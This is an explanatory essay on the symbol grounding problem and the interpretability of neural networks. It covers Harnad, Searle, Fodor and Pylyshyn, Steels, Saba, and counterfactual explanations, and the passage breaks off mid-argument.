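# Symbol grounding and the interpretability of neural networks

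## What are symbols, grounding and interpretability, and what is the argument that links them?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers. Most current artificial intelligence, from image recognition to chatbots, uses them. For decades, people have complained that it is hard to explain why a network produced a given output, and that networks have trouble with abstract reasoning, the kind that carries over to cases unlike the training examples. Some critics attribute both problems to the fact that networks compute with numbers that have no stated meaning, whereas logic and ordinary software compute with symbols. The argument often draws on the symbol grounding problem, Stevan Harnad's name for the puzzle of how symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself.

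### A rule and a network

A computer could pick out zebras in at least two ways. One is to follow the rule "if it has stripes and is a horse, it is a zebra." In logical notation, the rule is "for every x, Stripes(x) ∧ Horse(x) → Zebra(x)." The words "Stripes", "Horse" and "Zebra" are symbols, arbitrary tokens that a program handles by their shape alone. The program would run exactly as before if a programmer replaced them with S, H and Z. The letter x is a variable, a slot that the program can fill with any animal, and filling the slot is called binding. Because the rule covers every x, it applies to animals that nobody had in mind when writing it.

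A symbol system consists of such tokens and explicit rules for handling them, and its expressions can be interpreted systematically. The meaning of "striped horse", for example, follows from the meanings of "striped" and "horse" and the way they are combined, a property called compositionality. A representation whose parts stand for identifiable things and combine by stated rules is an explicit semantic model.

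The other way is a small neural network. Suppose that each picture is a grid of 100 by 100 grey pixels, which makes 10,000 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network has a middle layer of 50 units, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies every pixel value by a number of its own, a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function f. What comes out is the unit's activation:

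h_j = f(w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + … + w_j10000·x_10000)

A single output unit then does the same with the 50 activations, and the program prints "zebra" if the result is high enough. The network has 500,050 weights in total. A training program sets them by running labelled pictures through the network and nudging each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

Sometimes a unit's weights are easy to read. For example, a unit might have weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.5 on three neighbouring pixels and zero elsewhere. A bright-dark-bright strip with values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 gives a sum of 0.75, while an even grey patch of 0.6 gives 0. The unit responds to stripes, and an engineer could label it that way. But training need not produce units that are so easy to label. "Horse" may exist only as a pattern over many of the 50 units, each of which also takes part in the patterns for fences, shadows and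 dogs. This is a distributed representation. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, contrast it with a localist representation, in which each concept has its own identifier, as in the zebra rule. They add that networks can be localist too.

### Three questions about an internal state

Someone who asks whether the network "has a concept" of stripes may be asking whether the state means anything to the system, whether people can tell what it means, or whether the system can reason with it.

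The rule's token "Stripes" has only derived meaning, which comes from the programmer reading it as an English word. Intrinsic meaning is meaning that a token has for the system itself. Grounding is whatever connects a token or state to the thing it is about, other than an outside reader's interpretation. *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan, 2016) describes the symbols of classical AI as "parasitic on meanings in the heads of their designers" and looks to neural networks for a remedy, because they learn from raw data. The stripe unit, for example, at least responds to striped pictures. People accuse both kinds of system of "lacking semantics", but in different senses, and an argument that switches between those senses proves nothing about either system. Symbols lack a connection to the world, whereas networks lack a stated scheme that gives each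 part a meaning and builds the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can say what a system's parts represent and how they produce its behaviour. A state could have a meaning that nobody can identify. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) points out that opacity prevents a direct check on whether a network's hidden units relate to anything in the world, but does not show that they fail to. Alvarado and Humphreys, whose view is discussed in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), ask whether some representations are permanently unknowable because their features match no familiar linguistic concept. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever hold that what an AI system's states are about depends on its environment and social setting, so even a complete inspection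 of the weights might not settle what they are about.

Reasoning is also separate from meaning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, gave an example in Nautilus in late 2018. Anyone told that plonk implies queegle and that queegle is false can correctly infer that plonk is false, even though neither the reader nor the writer knows what a plonk is. The stripe unit is the reverse case, since its meaning is clear but an activation of 0.75 does not justify any inference on its own.

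### What opacity is

Zednik (2019) calls a computing system opaque when it is difficult to know why it does what it does or how it works. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* lists trade secrecy, the public's lack of technical training, and the complexity of the algorithms among the causes. The first two have little to do with neural networks as such, and regulation and education can reduce them. The argument about symbols concerns the complexity that remains even when an expert has full access to the system.

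With full access to the zebra network, the expert can print all 500,050 weights and, given patience, recompute any output by hand. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, calls networks "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense but "largely semantically unintelligible", because in general nobody can translate a network's formula into terms of horses, stripes or whatever else the network deals with. Critics of networks use "opacity" to mean this second condition, in which people have the numbers but cannot learn from them why the network produced a given output.

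Philosophers describe this difficulty in several ways. For Paul Humphreys, a process is epistemically opaque when a scientist cannot know all the factors that bear on whether its results deserve belief. Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system carries out, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of a particular execution, including the hardware and data. *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?* stresses that a system can have any one of these without the others. For example, someone might establish that the zebra network counts light-dark edges and then checks for a mane, without knowing which weights do the counting.

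Accounts differ on what a network's algorithm is. Duede holds that deep networks lack algorithmic transparency, because the algorithm develops during training and nobody can say which one it is. *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?*, which deals with programs used in cosmology, requires much less for algorithmic transparency, only that we know the program is a neural network. The two accounts probably use "algorithm" for different things. One is the general method of computing weighted sums, which every student of the subject knows. The other is the particular rule that 500,050 trained weights carry out, which may be known to no one. Only ignorance of the particular rule matters for the argument about symbols.

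John Zerilli, as Duede reports, distinguishes three properties that help show how a model's size affects its interpretability. A model is tractable if a computer can run it, intelligible to the extent that people can decipher the relations among its elements, and fathomable if a person can grasp straight away how it turns inputs into outputs. The zebra rule has all three properties. A list of 10,000 such rules would still be intelligible line by line, but nobody could grasp the whole list at once.

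Training raises a similar difficulty, because someone can know how training adjusts the weights without knowing why it ended at these weights rather than others. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), the training procedure is transparent and only the trained model is opaque. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), by contrast, distinguishes prediction opacity, which concerns the finished model, from learning opacity, which concerns the process that produced it. It suggests that the complexity of that process may be a major cause of learning opacity.

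A few philosophers accept that networks are opaque but doubt that transparency deserves so much attention. According to *What is Interpretability?*, Krishnan thinks the search for definitions is misguided because it reduces every problem that opacity causes to a demand for more transparent networks. Sullivan (2022) argues that scientists can use an opaque model to understand a phenomenon if they have good evidence linking the two.

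*Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (Raleigh and Knoks, 2025) draws on Creel and other recent work on opacity, and on Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's older attack on the idea that networks could model thought. The argument that follows joins the same two subjects.

### The argument in four steps

1. Neural networks have no explicit semantic model.
2. Explaining a system requires an explicit semantic model.
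3. Abstract reasoning requires an explicit semantic model.
4. So one lack causes both the opacity of networks and their weak reasoning.

Critics usually make only parts of this argument. Garnelo and colleagues, writing about networks that learn to play video games by trial and error, list opacity and the inability to reason abstractly among several shortcomings. They propose one remedy, a network that feeds a symbolic component. Proposing a single remedy suggests that the two problems have a common cause, but they do not claim this, and they allow that the symbolic component might itself be a neural network. Marcus stresses reasoning. In the *Nautilus* essay, he mentions opacity mostly as an excuse used by people who deny that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has known limits. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, criticizes both unreliable reasoning and poor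 explainability, and wants a formal semantics for deep learning, meaning a precise mapping between what a network computes and statements in a logic.

Step 2 has its own supporters. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe a network's lack of explainability as the lack of a formally defined semantics "or even intuitive explanation", and *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* treats "semantic transparency" as fundamental to explainability.

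In *Making AI Meaningful Again*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) focus on how well neural networks perform. They blame the networks' brittleness on the absence of the categories that people use to make sense of the world, and propose to supply them through logic and ontologies, which are explicit catalogues of kinds of things and their relations. One of their examples is a German sentence about ordering a man named Mehl to run, which Google Translate rendered in January 2019 as "We have ordered flour to run." This example is weak evidence for their view, because they attribute the mistake to a shortage of training sentences with surnames used in that way, and more data could fix that without adding explicit semantics.

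#### Do networks lack a semantic model?

Step 1 depends on the word "explicit". In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) point out that some networks correspond exactly to systems of logic. One example is the Hopfield network, an early design that settles into stable states. In principle, one can rewrite it as a list of logical sentences, each with a penalty for violating it, and the best stable states are those with the smallest total penalty. Even the output layer of an ordinary image classifier, which picks one label out of many, amounts to a set of sentences of the form "a picture with this label has none of the others".

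They also give the reason for caution, which is that any network can represent any body of knowledge if the translation is unrestricted. The mere existence of a translation is therefore worthless, and proving that one exists does not show how to carry it out. If step 1 were false, steps 2 and 3 could still be true, but they would no longer count against networks.

#### Does explanation need one?

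Step 2 has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, the system itself must contain the explicit model. That seems too demanding, since a geologist can explain a landslide even though the hillside contains no model. On the weak reading, the person explaining the system must end up with such a model, whatever its source. This is more plausible, but the conclusion no longer follows, because people might build the model by studying the network. d'Avila Garcez's own method of extracting symbolic rules from trained networks depends on that possibility. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rely on it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

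Duede describes a case in which mathematicians used a network to form a conjecture without reading its hidden units. They suspected a link between the geometry of knots and an algebraic quantity, the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for chance. They then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input. It was most sensitive to three measurements, and the mathematicians based their conjecture on these. They had learned which inputs mattered, though not how the network combined them. It helped that the inputs already had names, unlike the pixels in a picture of a zebra.

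#### Does reasoning need one?

The best case for step 3 rests on long chains of inference. D'Avila Garcez observes that a symbolic rule such as "if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C" holds over any number of steps, whereas small errors in a network's calculations build up. For example, if each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps is right about 37% of the time. This supports a need for precise steps or some way of catching errors, but whether only an explicit model can provide them is a separate empirical question.

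In Marcus's version, the networks that captured the facts of human language had mechanisms matching operations over variables, and networks without them failed. This claim and step 2 could each be right without the other. If only step 2 is right, there could be networks that reason well by means nobody can explain. If only Marcus's claim is right, researchers might explain a network completely, including why it cannot do algebra.

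If all three premises hold, step 4 follows, but the remedy does not. An explicit semantic model might be necessary for explanation but not sufficient, because a network with a label on every unit could still have far too many units for anyone to follow. d'Avila Garcez and Odense recommend logic as the remedy for both faults, yet in the same passage they attribute opacity to the "possibly huge number of neurons".

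## What is the symbol grounding problem, and what part did Harnad give to neural networks?

Harnad, a psychologist, raised the symbol grounding problem as an objection to symbolic AI, not to neural networks. A leading theory at the time held that the mind is a symbol system and that thinking consists of manipulating symbols. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) argued that the mind must be more than a symbol system, because nothing in such a system connects its symbols to the things they are about. He proposed using neural networks to make that connection.

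### Eight properties of a symbol system

Harnad wanted a strict definition, and put one together from work by Allen Newell, Fodor, Pylyshyn and others. A symbol system has eight properties:

1. It contains arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer.
2. It manipulates the tokens by explicit rules.
3. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens.
4. The rules respond only to the shapes of the tokens, never to their meanings.
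5. The manipulation consists of combining and recombining tokens.
6. Some tokens are primitive.
7. Others are composite strings.
8. The whole system and all its parts have a systematic interpretation, for example as standing for objects or describing situations.

A thermostat behaves as if it follows the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it does not contain that rule. Almost anything behaves as if it follows some rule, so Harnad requires the system to contain the rule as a string of tokens that it can take apart and recombine.

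By this definition, neural networks are not symbol systems. Harnad accepts Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that the patterns in a network do not break down and recombine according to a formal syntax, so networks lack the seventh and eighth properties. An observer can still interpret a network's states one at a time. However, most networks run as simulations on ordinary computers, which are symbol systems. In one footnote, Harnad treats this as an implementation detail. In another, he allows that if simulated networks can do everything that physical ones can, then connectionism, the neural-network approach to the mind, is just a special family of symbolic algorithms.

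### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

Harnad's first illustration of the problem comes from the philosopher John Searle. Suppose a computer answers messages in Chinese so well that nobody can distinguish its replies from a native speaker's, even over a lifetime of testing. According to the symbolic theory, the computer understands Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines taking the computer's place in a room. He receives strings of characters, uses the program's rules to manipulate them by shape, and hands back the resulting strings. His replies would be as good as the computer's, but he would not understand any of them. The computer does only what Searle does, so it does not understand them either.

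A common objection is that Searle is only one part of the system. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, points out that Searle's failure to understand Chinese does not prove that the whole system, including the rule books and the input and output channels, fails to understand it. Müller thinks the main argument does not need the room. The argument is that manipulating symbols by shape is not sufficient for meaning, and a computer only manipulates symbols by shape, so a computer will not acquire meaning. Anyone who thinks the whole room could understand Chinese will reject the first premise, which the story of the room does not prove. On Müller's reading, Searle leaves us with the task of explaining how a system can understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator does not.

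Harnad's own example is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. In the difficult version of the example, a person tries to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone. Each entry leads to more unknown characters, which have to be looked up in turn. Codebreakers have managed something similar with ancient languages, but they already knew another language and a good deal about the world. In the second version, which Harnad considers impossible, the learner has no first language, and even access to everything ever written in Chinese would not help. A mind that was purely a symbol system would be in this position.

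The symbols in the dictionary do have meanings for Chinese readers. Harnad concludes that the symbols in a computer, like those in a book, have only derived meaning, which depends on someone interpreting them. The meanings of our thoughts do not depend on anyone else's interpretation, so he argues that thinking cannot consist only of manipulating symbols. He limits this conclusion to theories of the mind. An automated dictionary built from ungrounded symbols can be useful even if the symbols mean nothing to the machine.

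Even so, he suspected that ungrounded symbols also cause practical trouble. A program might describe a scene sensibly and then turn out not to "know" that a phone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Programmers can add a rule about phones, but Harnad thought this only added more meaningless symbols and that similar gaps would soon appear. Landgrebe and Smith nearly reverse this diagnosis, blaming the brittleness of neural networks on a lack of explicit categories. Harnad's evidence is anecdotal, and a program could make the mistake about the phone because nobody had entered the relevant fact.

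Fodor replied to the grounding problem that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad objects that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition. Many supporters of the symbolic theory imagined a self-contained reasoning module to which engineers could later attach cameras and other devices. But a camera delivers an array of brightness values, and something still has to pick out the horses. Harnad and Fodor both think that symbols need a connection to the world, but they disagree about how much of cognition that connection explains. Harnad tries to specify the connection in his own proposal.

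### How "zebra" could get its meaning

Harnad starts with two abilities. Discrimination is judging whether two things are the same and, if not, how different they are. Identification is giving a thing its category name. People can tell two horses apart without knowing what horses are, so the two abilities may need different internal representations.

The system discriminates between objects using iconic representations, which are analog copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses. It can compare two horses by superimposing their icons and measuring the mismatch. Icons don't work for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. The icon of a horse seen from one side may look more like that of a mule than like that of a horse seen from the front. The system therefore needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably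 distinguish horses from whatever they might be confused with. Some feature detectors may be innate, but the one for horses is probably learned.

A name attached to a categorical representation is not yet a symbol in the strict sense. The system has a label that it produces whenever a horse is in view, and it cannot use that label to state anything. That takes a third kind of representation, the symbolic, which strings names together into statements about categories:

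"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

If the system can already recognize horses and stripes by sight, "zebra" inherits their grounding. Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognize one from this definition. The same method works for things that nobody could ever observe. A later paper, *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (Harnad, 1993), defines a "peekaboo unicorn" as a horse with a horn that vanishes without a trace whenever anyone looks at it or tries to measure it. The term is as well grounded as "zebra", provided that "horse", "horn", "vanish" and the other words in the definition are grounded. Harnad claims only that people must ground some words directly, not that "horse" is one of them.

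Harnad used neural networks for the second stage. A network receives icons with feedback about their names, and adjusts its weights until it finds features that sort the icons correctly. Some philosophers and psychologists doubted that such features exist, because no single feature seems common to every view of every horse. Harnad replied that nobody had looked for them properly, and that introspection is a poor way to look. In 1993 he added that the network is only a placeholder in his theory, and that any other mechanism that can learn the features would work.

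The symbolic part of this system is unusual because the icons and feature detectors behind the names, as well as the formal rules, constrain how the system uses those names. Harnad concedes that such a system might no longer fit his definition of a symbol system, and in 1990 he knew of no formal analysis of one. The theory therefore doesn't explain how the sensory side should constrain combinations more complicated than "horse & stripes".

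Harnad argued that a purely symbolic model lacks the link between symbols and objects, while a purely connectionist model links names to objects but lacks the ability to combine them, so the network "is not yet amenable to a full systematic semantic interpretation". He was more guarded in 1993, when he wrote that "grounded" does not properly apply to a network without symbols, because symbols are what need grounding. He also rejected the idea that a network is grounded when its inputs are themselves symbols, such as written descriptions of a scene, because its internal states then correlate only with other symbols.

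### Readable symbols that mean nothing to the machine

The eighth property in Harnad's definition of a symbol system is that the system can be interpreted systematically. He argues that even if people could read such a system perfectly, its symbols would still mean nothing to the system itself. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater had taken the grounding problem to be that outsiders can reinterpret a system's symbols arbitrarily. Harnad answered that the problem would remain even if someone proved that only one interpretation was possible, because that interpretation would still come from outside.

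Interpretability and meaning are therefore separate properties, and the grounding problem doesn't support the claim that networks are opaque. The Chinese room and the dictionary concern systems that manipulate symbols, not how hard it is to read a network's weights. Harnad does hold that networks lack a systematic interpretation, which is close to the first step of the argument about opacity and weak reasoning. But he takes this claim from Fodor and Pylyshyn, and it depends on their reasons rather than on the grounding problem.

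In Harnad's theory, a network's hidden units detect features, and he considers it a mistake to assign them any semantic content. Researchers could still explain much about the network by finding out which features the units detect.

### Networks that learned to sort lines

In *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991) tested the network part of the theory on a very small scale by examining whether networks develop categorical perception when they learn category names. In categorical perception, perceived differences shrink within a category and grow across its boundary. For example, people see two shades of yellow as more alike than a yellow and a green that are just as far apart in wavelength.

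The networks had to sort eight "lines", of lengths 1 to 8, into short (1 to 4) and long (5 to 8). The team presented the lines in six codes. In the simplest, the place code, a line of length 4 is 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0. In the thermometer code, it is 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0. The thermometer code preserves some of the structure of real lines, because lines 4 and 5 differ in one digit and lines 4 and 8 differ in four. In the place code, every pair of lines differs by the same amount. The other four codes were variants of these two in which values spilled over into neighbouring units or suppressed them.

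Training had two stages. First, each network learned to reproduce its input as its output, which forced it to tell the lines apart without naming them. The team then measured how far apart the network placed each pair of lines. With three hidden units, whose activations are x₁, x₂ and x₃ for one line and y₁, y₂ and y₃ for the other, the distance is:

d = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + (x₃ − y₃)²)

In the second stage, the network also learned the category names, and the team measured the distances again. They trained 50 networks per code in the first stage and used each as the starting point for ten more in the second.

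Categorical perception appeared with all six codes, meaning that lines in the same category moved closer together, lines in different categories moved apart, or both. The effect persisted with 12 hidden units, more than the number of inputs, so it did not arise merely from squeezing the data through a narrow layer. The effect was much weaker, and absent with some codes, when the team compared networks that had only learned to copy with separate networks that had also learned names.

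Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995), in *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, repeated the experiment with 12 lines and three categories and got much the same results. They also taught some networks the names of only the shortest and longest lines in each category, then tested them on the six lines in between. A network with a blurred thermometer code placed these in the right categories, but one with the plain place code did not, presumably because nothing in that code marks line 2 as similar to line 1. This fits Harnad's view that learning categories depends on icons that resemble the objects.

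The experiments provide limited evidence about grounding. The "lines" were strings of numbers chosen by the researchers, and no network received an image of a line. Harnad himself called these toy networks in 1993, and by the standard he set then, the names were not connected to anything in the world. Sorting lines by length also requires only a threshold, and the task includes nothing like combining "horse" with "stripes". Greco, Cangelosi and Harnad moved on to networks that name geometric shapes in *A connectionist model for categorical perception and symbol grounding*. But when Cangelosi reviewed the field in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, the step from grounded names to relationships between symbols still needed the most research.

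### How many words need grounding

A learner has to ground only some words directly if it can learn the rest from definitions. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues calculated how few words would be enough. They drew each dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from every defining word to the word it defines. They then repeatedly removed words that did not help define any other remaining word, until no more could be removed. The words left over, called the Kernel, are enough to define the whole dictionary.

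A set smaller than the Kernel can also do this. Loops in the definitions stop a reader from learning every word from the dictionary alone. If a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", a reader who knows neither word can't learn them from those definitions. But a reader who knows at least one word from every loop can learn all the others by looking them up in the right order. The smallest set that works is therefore the smallest one that includes at least one word from every loop. Finding such a set is extremely hard to compute for graphs in general, but it proved manageable for dictionaries.

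| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The smallest sets contain between 1.3% and 1.5% of the words analysed, though the figures for the two larger dictionaries may be slightly above the true minimum. Each dictionary has a vast number of such sets, so there is no single list of words that everyone must learn first.

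These numbers probably understate what a learner needs. The team used only the most common meaning of each word and ignored grammar, treating a definition as an unordered collection of content words. A real learner would also have to understand words such as "with" and "not" and know how the words in a definition combine.

The results also fit a little poorly with the idea that people ground this basic vocabulary through their senses. More than half of the words in each grounding set come from the Core, a densely interlinked part of the Kernel. People learn Core words early and use them often, but these words are no more concrete on average than words outside the Kernel, and those in grounding sets are less concrete than other Core words. An earlier paper, *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (Picard, Lord and colleagues, 2013), also reported a Kernel of about 10% of the dictionary,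 but its grounding sets were about as large as the Core. It also found that Kernel words outside the Core were more abstract than the rest of the dictionary, whereas the 2014 study found them more concrete.

### Whether the meaning may come from a teacher

Taddeo and Floridi's *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005) reviewed eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and rejected all of them. They hold that a real solution must meet the "zero semantical commitment condition", under which the machine may not start with any built-in meanings or receive them from someone who already understands the symbols. It may have sensors, motors, learning algorithms and other resources, as long as these do not contain meanings.

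To show why Harnad's system fails, they imagine a robot called PERC, with a camera and a neural network, that is supposed to form a category such as "quadruped animal". If PERC learns from labelled examples, the person who chose the examples and corrected the answers already had the category. If it looks for patterns without labels, its designers still have to build in biases about what to look for, and someone has to check whether the resulting groups make sense. They argue that in both cases the meaning comes from people.

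Harnad's 1993 paper contains a partial answer, in which a network learns from the consequences of a creature's actions. The creature might live on mushrooms that look almost the same, though some are edible and others mildly poisonous. It gets sick if it eats the wrong kind and goes hungry if it avoids the right kind. These consequences train its internal network to tell the two apart, without an outside teacher who knows the difference. But this answer doesn't satisfy the ban on built-in resources, because getting sick counts as a mistake only for a creature that already has something at stake.

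Müller thinks the condition is impossible to meet because using a symbol rightly or wrongly presupposes a standard of success, which a system without goals lacks. Floridi and Taddeo later proposed a solution in which a robot's symbols get their first meanings from internal states that correspond to its actions, such as following a wall. Müller replies that if the robot is trying to achieve something, someone has given it a goal, which violates the condition. If it is not, he sees no more reason to credit it with meaning than a sunflower turning towards the sun.

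Müller (2009) had earlier made a related argument against the theory that the mind is a digital computer in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*. He argues that the computer either works on symbols that already have meaning, or works on meaningless symbols and so lacks the mental processes directed at the world that grounding requires. Harnad could dispute this requirement, since in his theory the link from horses to the name "horse" is purely causal and does not require the network to think about horses first.

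### Steels's robots

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008), the AI researcher Luc Steels claimed that experiments had solved the problem. He begins with Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s that could carry out commands such as going to the next room and approaching a large pyramid. Shakey's words were connected to the world, but its programmers had worked out every connection by hand. Steels thinks that a robot must establish its own categories and symbols, and that learning from labelled examples is not enough because people still choose the examples and supply the words.

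In his main experiment, robots play a guessing game with coloured samples on a table. One robot picks a sample, finds a colour category that fits it and none of the others, and utters a word for that category. The second robot points to the sample it takes the word to mean, and the first indicates whether it is correct. The robots start without categories or words. When a robot cannot distinguish the chosen sample from the rest, it creates a new category around that colour. When it has no word for a category, it makes one from random syllables, such as "wabado". After each success, both robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. After a failure, they weaken the link between the word and the category. In a population of 20 agents, a shared vocabulary emerged and the success rate approached 100%.

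The robots successfully use a word like "wabado" to pick out colours, but a human observer has to examine their categories or watch them play to learn what it refers to. Harnad criticized the reverse case, in which symbols are readable to humans but ungrounded.

In *Language and the game of life*, a commentary on an earlier paper about the same game, Harnad (2005) objected that colours are not typical categories and that language is more than naming. In his view, language evolved because it lets people acquire new categories through instruction, such as learning what a zebra is from a description. The game's colour words never combine into such descriptions, so by his 1990 standard they are labels and not yet symbols. Steels does mention further experiments in which robots developed words for spatial relations and some grammatical structure.

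Müller objects instead that the programmers decided what counts as success in the game, so the standard still comes from outside. This objection is hard to avoid for any machine that people build. Müller also compares the robots to a model of lactation, which does not produce milk. That comparison assumes that meaning is a product of particular biological processes, which Steels explicitly rejects. Steels compares meaning to money, which kept working when the euro replaced the franc and the lira because it depends on agreements, not on what coins are made of.

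Part of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution. According to *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), the problem is ill-posed because it assumes that intelligence is symbol manipulation. Müller distinguishes the easy grounding problem of explaining and reproducing what meaning enables people to do from the hard one of explaining how physical processes give rise to meaning. He thinks that the hard problem involves conscious experience and that robots like Steels's do not address it. In 1993, Harnad had allowed that even a robot with all the abilities of a person might have no meanings of its own, although he bet that it would.

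## Does the way networks combine information make them impossible to explain?

Harnad took the claim that networks lack a systematic interpretation from Fodor and Pylyshyn, who were writing in 1988 about the architecture of the human mind. The AI researcher Walid Saba later adapted their argument to conclude that nobody will ever be able to explain what a neural network does.

### The argument from systematicity

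In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first, which they call Classical, writes expressions on a tape, and whenever one of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" physically contains A, and the same rule works for "C and D" and for much longer expressions. The second machine is a network with one node for "A and B" and another for A, wired so that exciting the first excites the second. The node for "A and B" does not contain the node for A, even though its label contains the letter A. The labels are there for human readers, and changing them would not affect how the network runs.

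In their view, it makes no difference if each node is really a pattern over many units. The parts of such a pattern are constituents only if they stand for something, as the words in a sentence do.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence that the mind works like the first machine is systematicity. Someone who learned English from a phrase book could know how to say that John loves the girl without knowing how to say that the girl loves John, but no native speaker is like that. If people build sentences out of words and phrases, the knowledge needed for one sentence is enough for the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought is systematic too, including in animals. An animal without systematic thought might learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but be unable to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They suspect that animal minds are not often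 like that, though they allow for exceptions, such as a response to the shape of a predator.

Compositionality also requires a word to mean about the same thing in every sentence. For example, if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference works only if "slower than" has the same meaning throughout. Idioms are the exception, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean does not help anyone understand "kicked the bucket".

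Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that an engineer could wire up a systematic network. But the engineer could just as easily wire up one that infers P from "P and Q and R" and not from "P and Q". The design doesn't rule out such gaps, which human minds do not seem to have. Fodor and Pylyshyn also accept that a network could implement a Classical machine. They say the network would then be a model of the mind's hardware, and the theory of thinking would still be Classical.

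Their conclusion is therefore about what a design guarantees. To find out whether a particular trained network behaves systematically, researchers have to test its behaviour.

### Saba's argument

Writing in Communications of the ACM, Saba argues as follows:

1. There can be no explanation without semantics.
2. There can be no semantics without invertible compositionality, meaning a way to get back from a whole to its parts.
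3. Composition in deep neural networks is irreversible.
4. So nobody can explain deep neural networks.

Saba describes explanation as "inference in reverse," meaning that we justify a decision by retracing the steps that led to it. A symbolic system allows this because the structure of its expressions records how the parts fit together. A network adds its units' values into weighted sums, and Saba says the individual units are then lost. He credits the view of explanation to Kieran Browne and Ben Swift, and the claims about symbolic systems and networks to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

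### Loans, pixels and hubcaps

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, begin with a puzzle about counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed an automated decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant earns £30,000, and that it would have agreed at £45,000. To find such an explanation, a program looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the output:

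minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ y

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, f is the network, y is the original decision, y′ is a different one, and d measures how far apart the two inputs are. Researchers had already used this search on pictures, where it produces adversarial examples. These pictures are changed too slightly for people to notice, but the network confidently misclassifies them. The same search can therefore produce either a helpful explanation or a baffling mistake.

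Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations, recognized that these overlap with adversarial examples but thought they differed in two ways. Standard adversarial examples make small changes to many pixels, whereas a good explanation changes only a few things. They also argued that adversarial images fall outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a way the world could have been. Browne and Swift reply that other researchers have fooled networks by changing a single pixel, and that adversarial images can still work when printed and photographed. They think the difference lies in what the numbers stand for, which is why they say that "there can be no explanation without semantics". An applicant knows what an income is, but nobody learns much from hearing that a picture counts as a building because of the redness of one pixel.

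Browne and Swift use "semantics" in a modest sense, in which a hidden unit means "whiskers" to the extent that its activity reliably goes along with whiskers. The unit does not have to combine with others according to rules. The loan explanation requires even less, because it uses only the names of the inputs and does not examine the inside of the network. So Saba's first premise is plausible if it means that an explanation must use terms its audience understands. But his second premise needs "semantics" to mean a compositional language inside the network. Browne and Swift's argument gives no reason to think that explanation requires such a language, and unless it does, the two premises do not together support his conclusion.

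Browne and Swift also leave open whether researchers can find meanings in the hidden layers. If they can, they might explain why a network labelled a picture "building" by saying that neuron 41435, which usually responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32, and that at 0.87 the label would have been "car". The evidence available in 2020 was mixed. Researchers had found one neuron that responded to golf balls, tennis balls and footballs, and another that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

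### A neuron with an output of 0.87

Saba thinks the hubcap explanation would fail even if the neuron did respond to hubcaps. Suppose it has only two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂. Its function f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so an output of 0.87 tells us only that

w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ = 0.87

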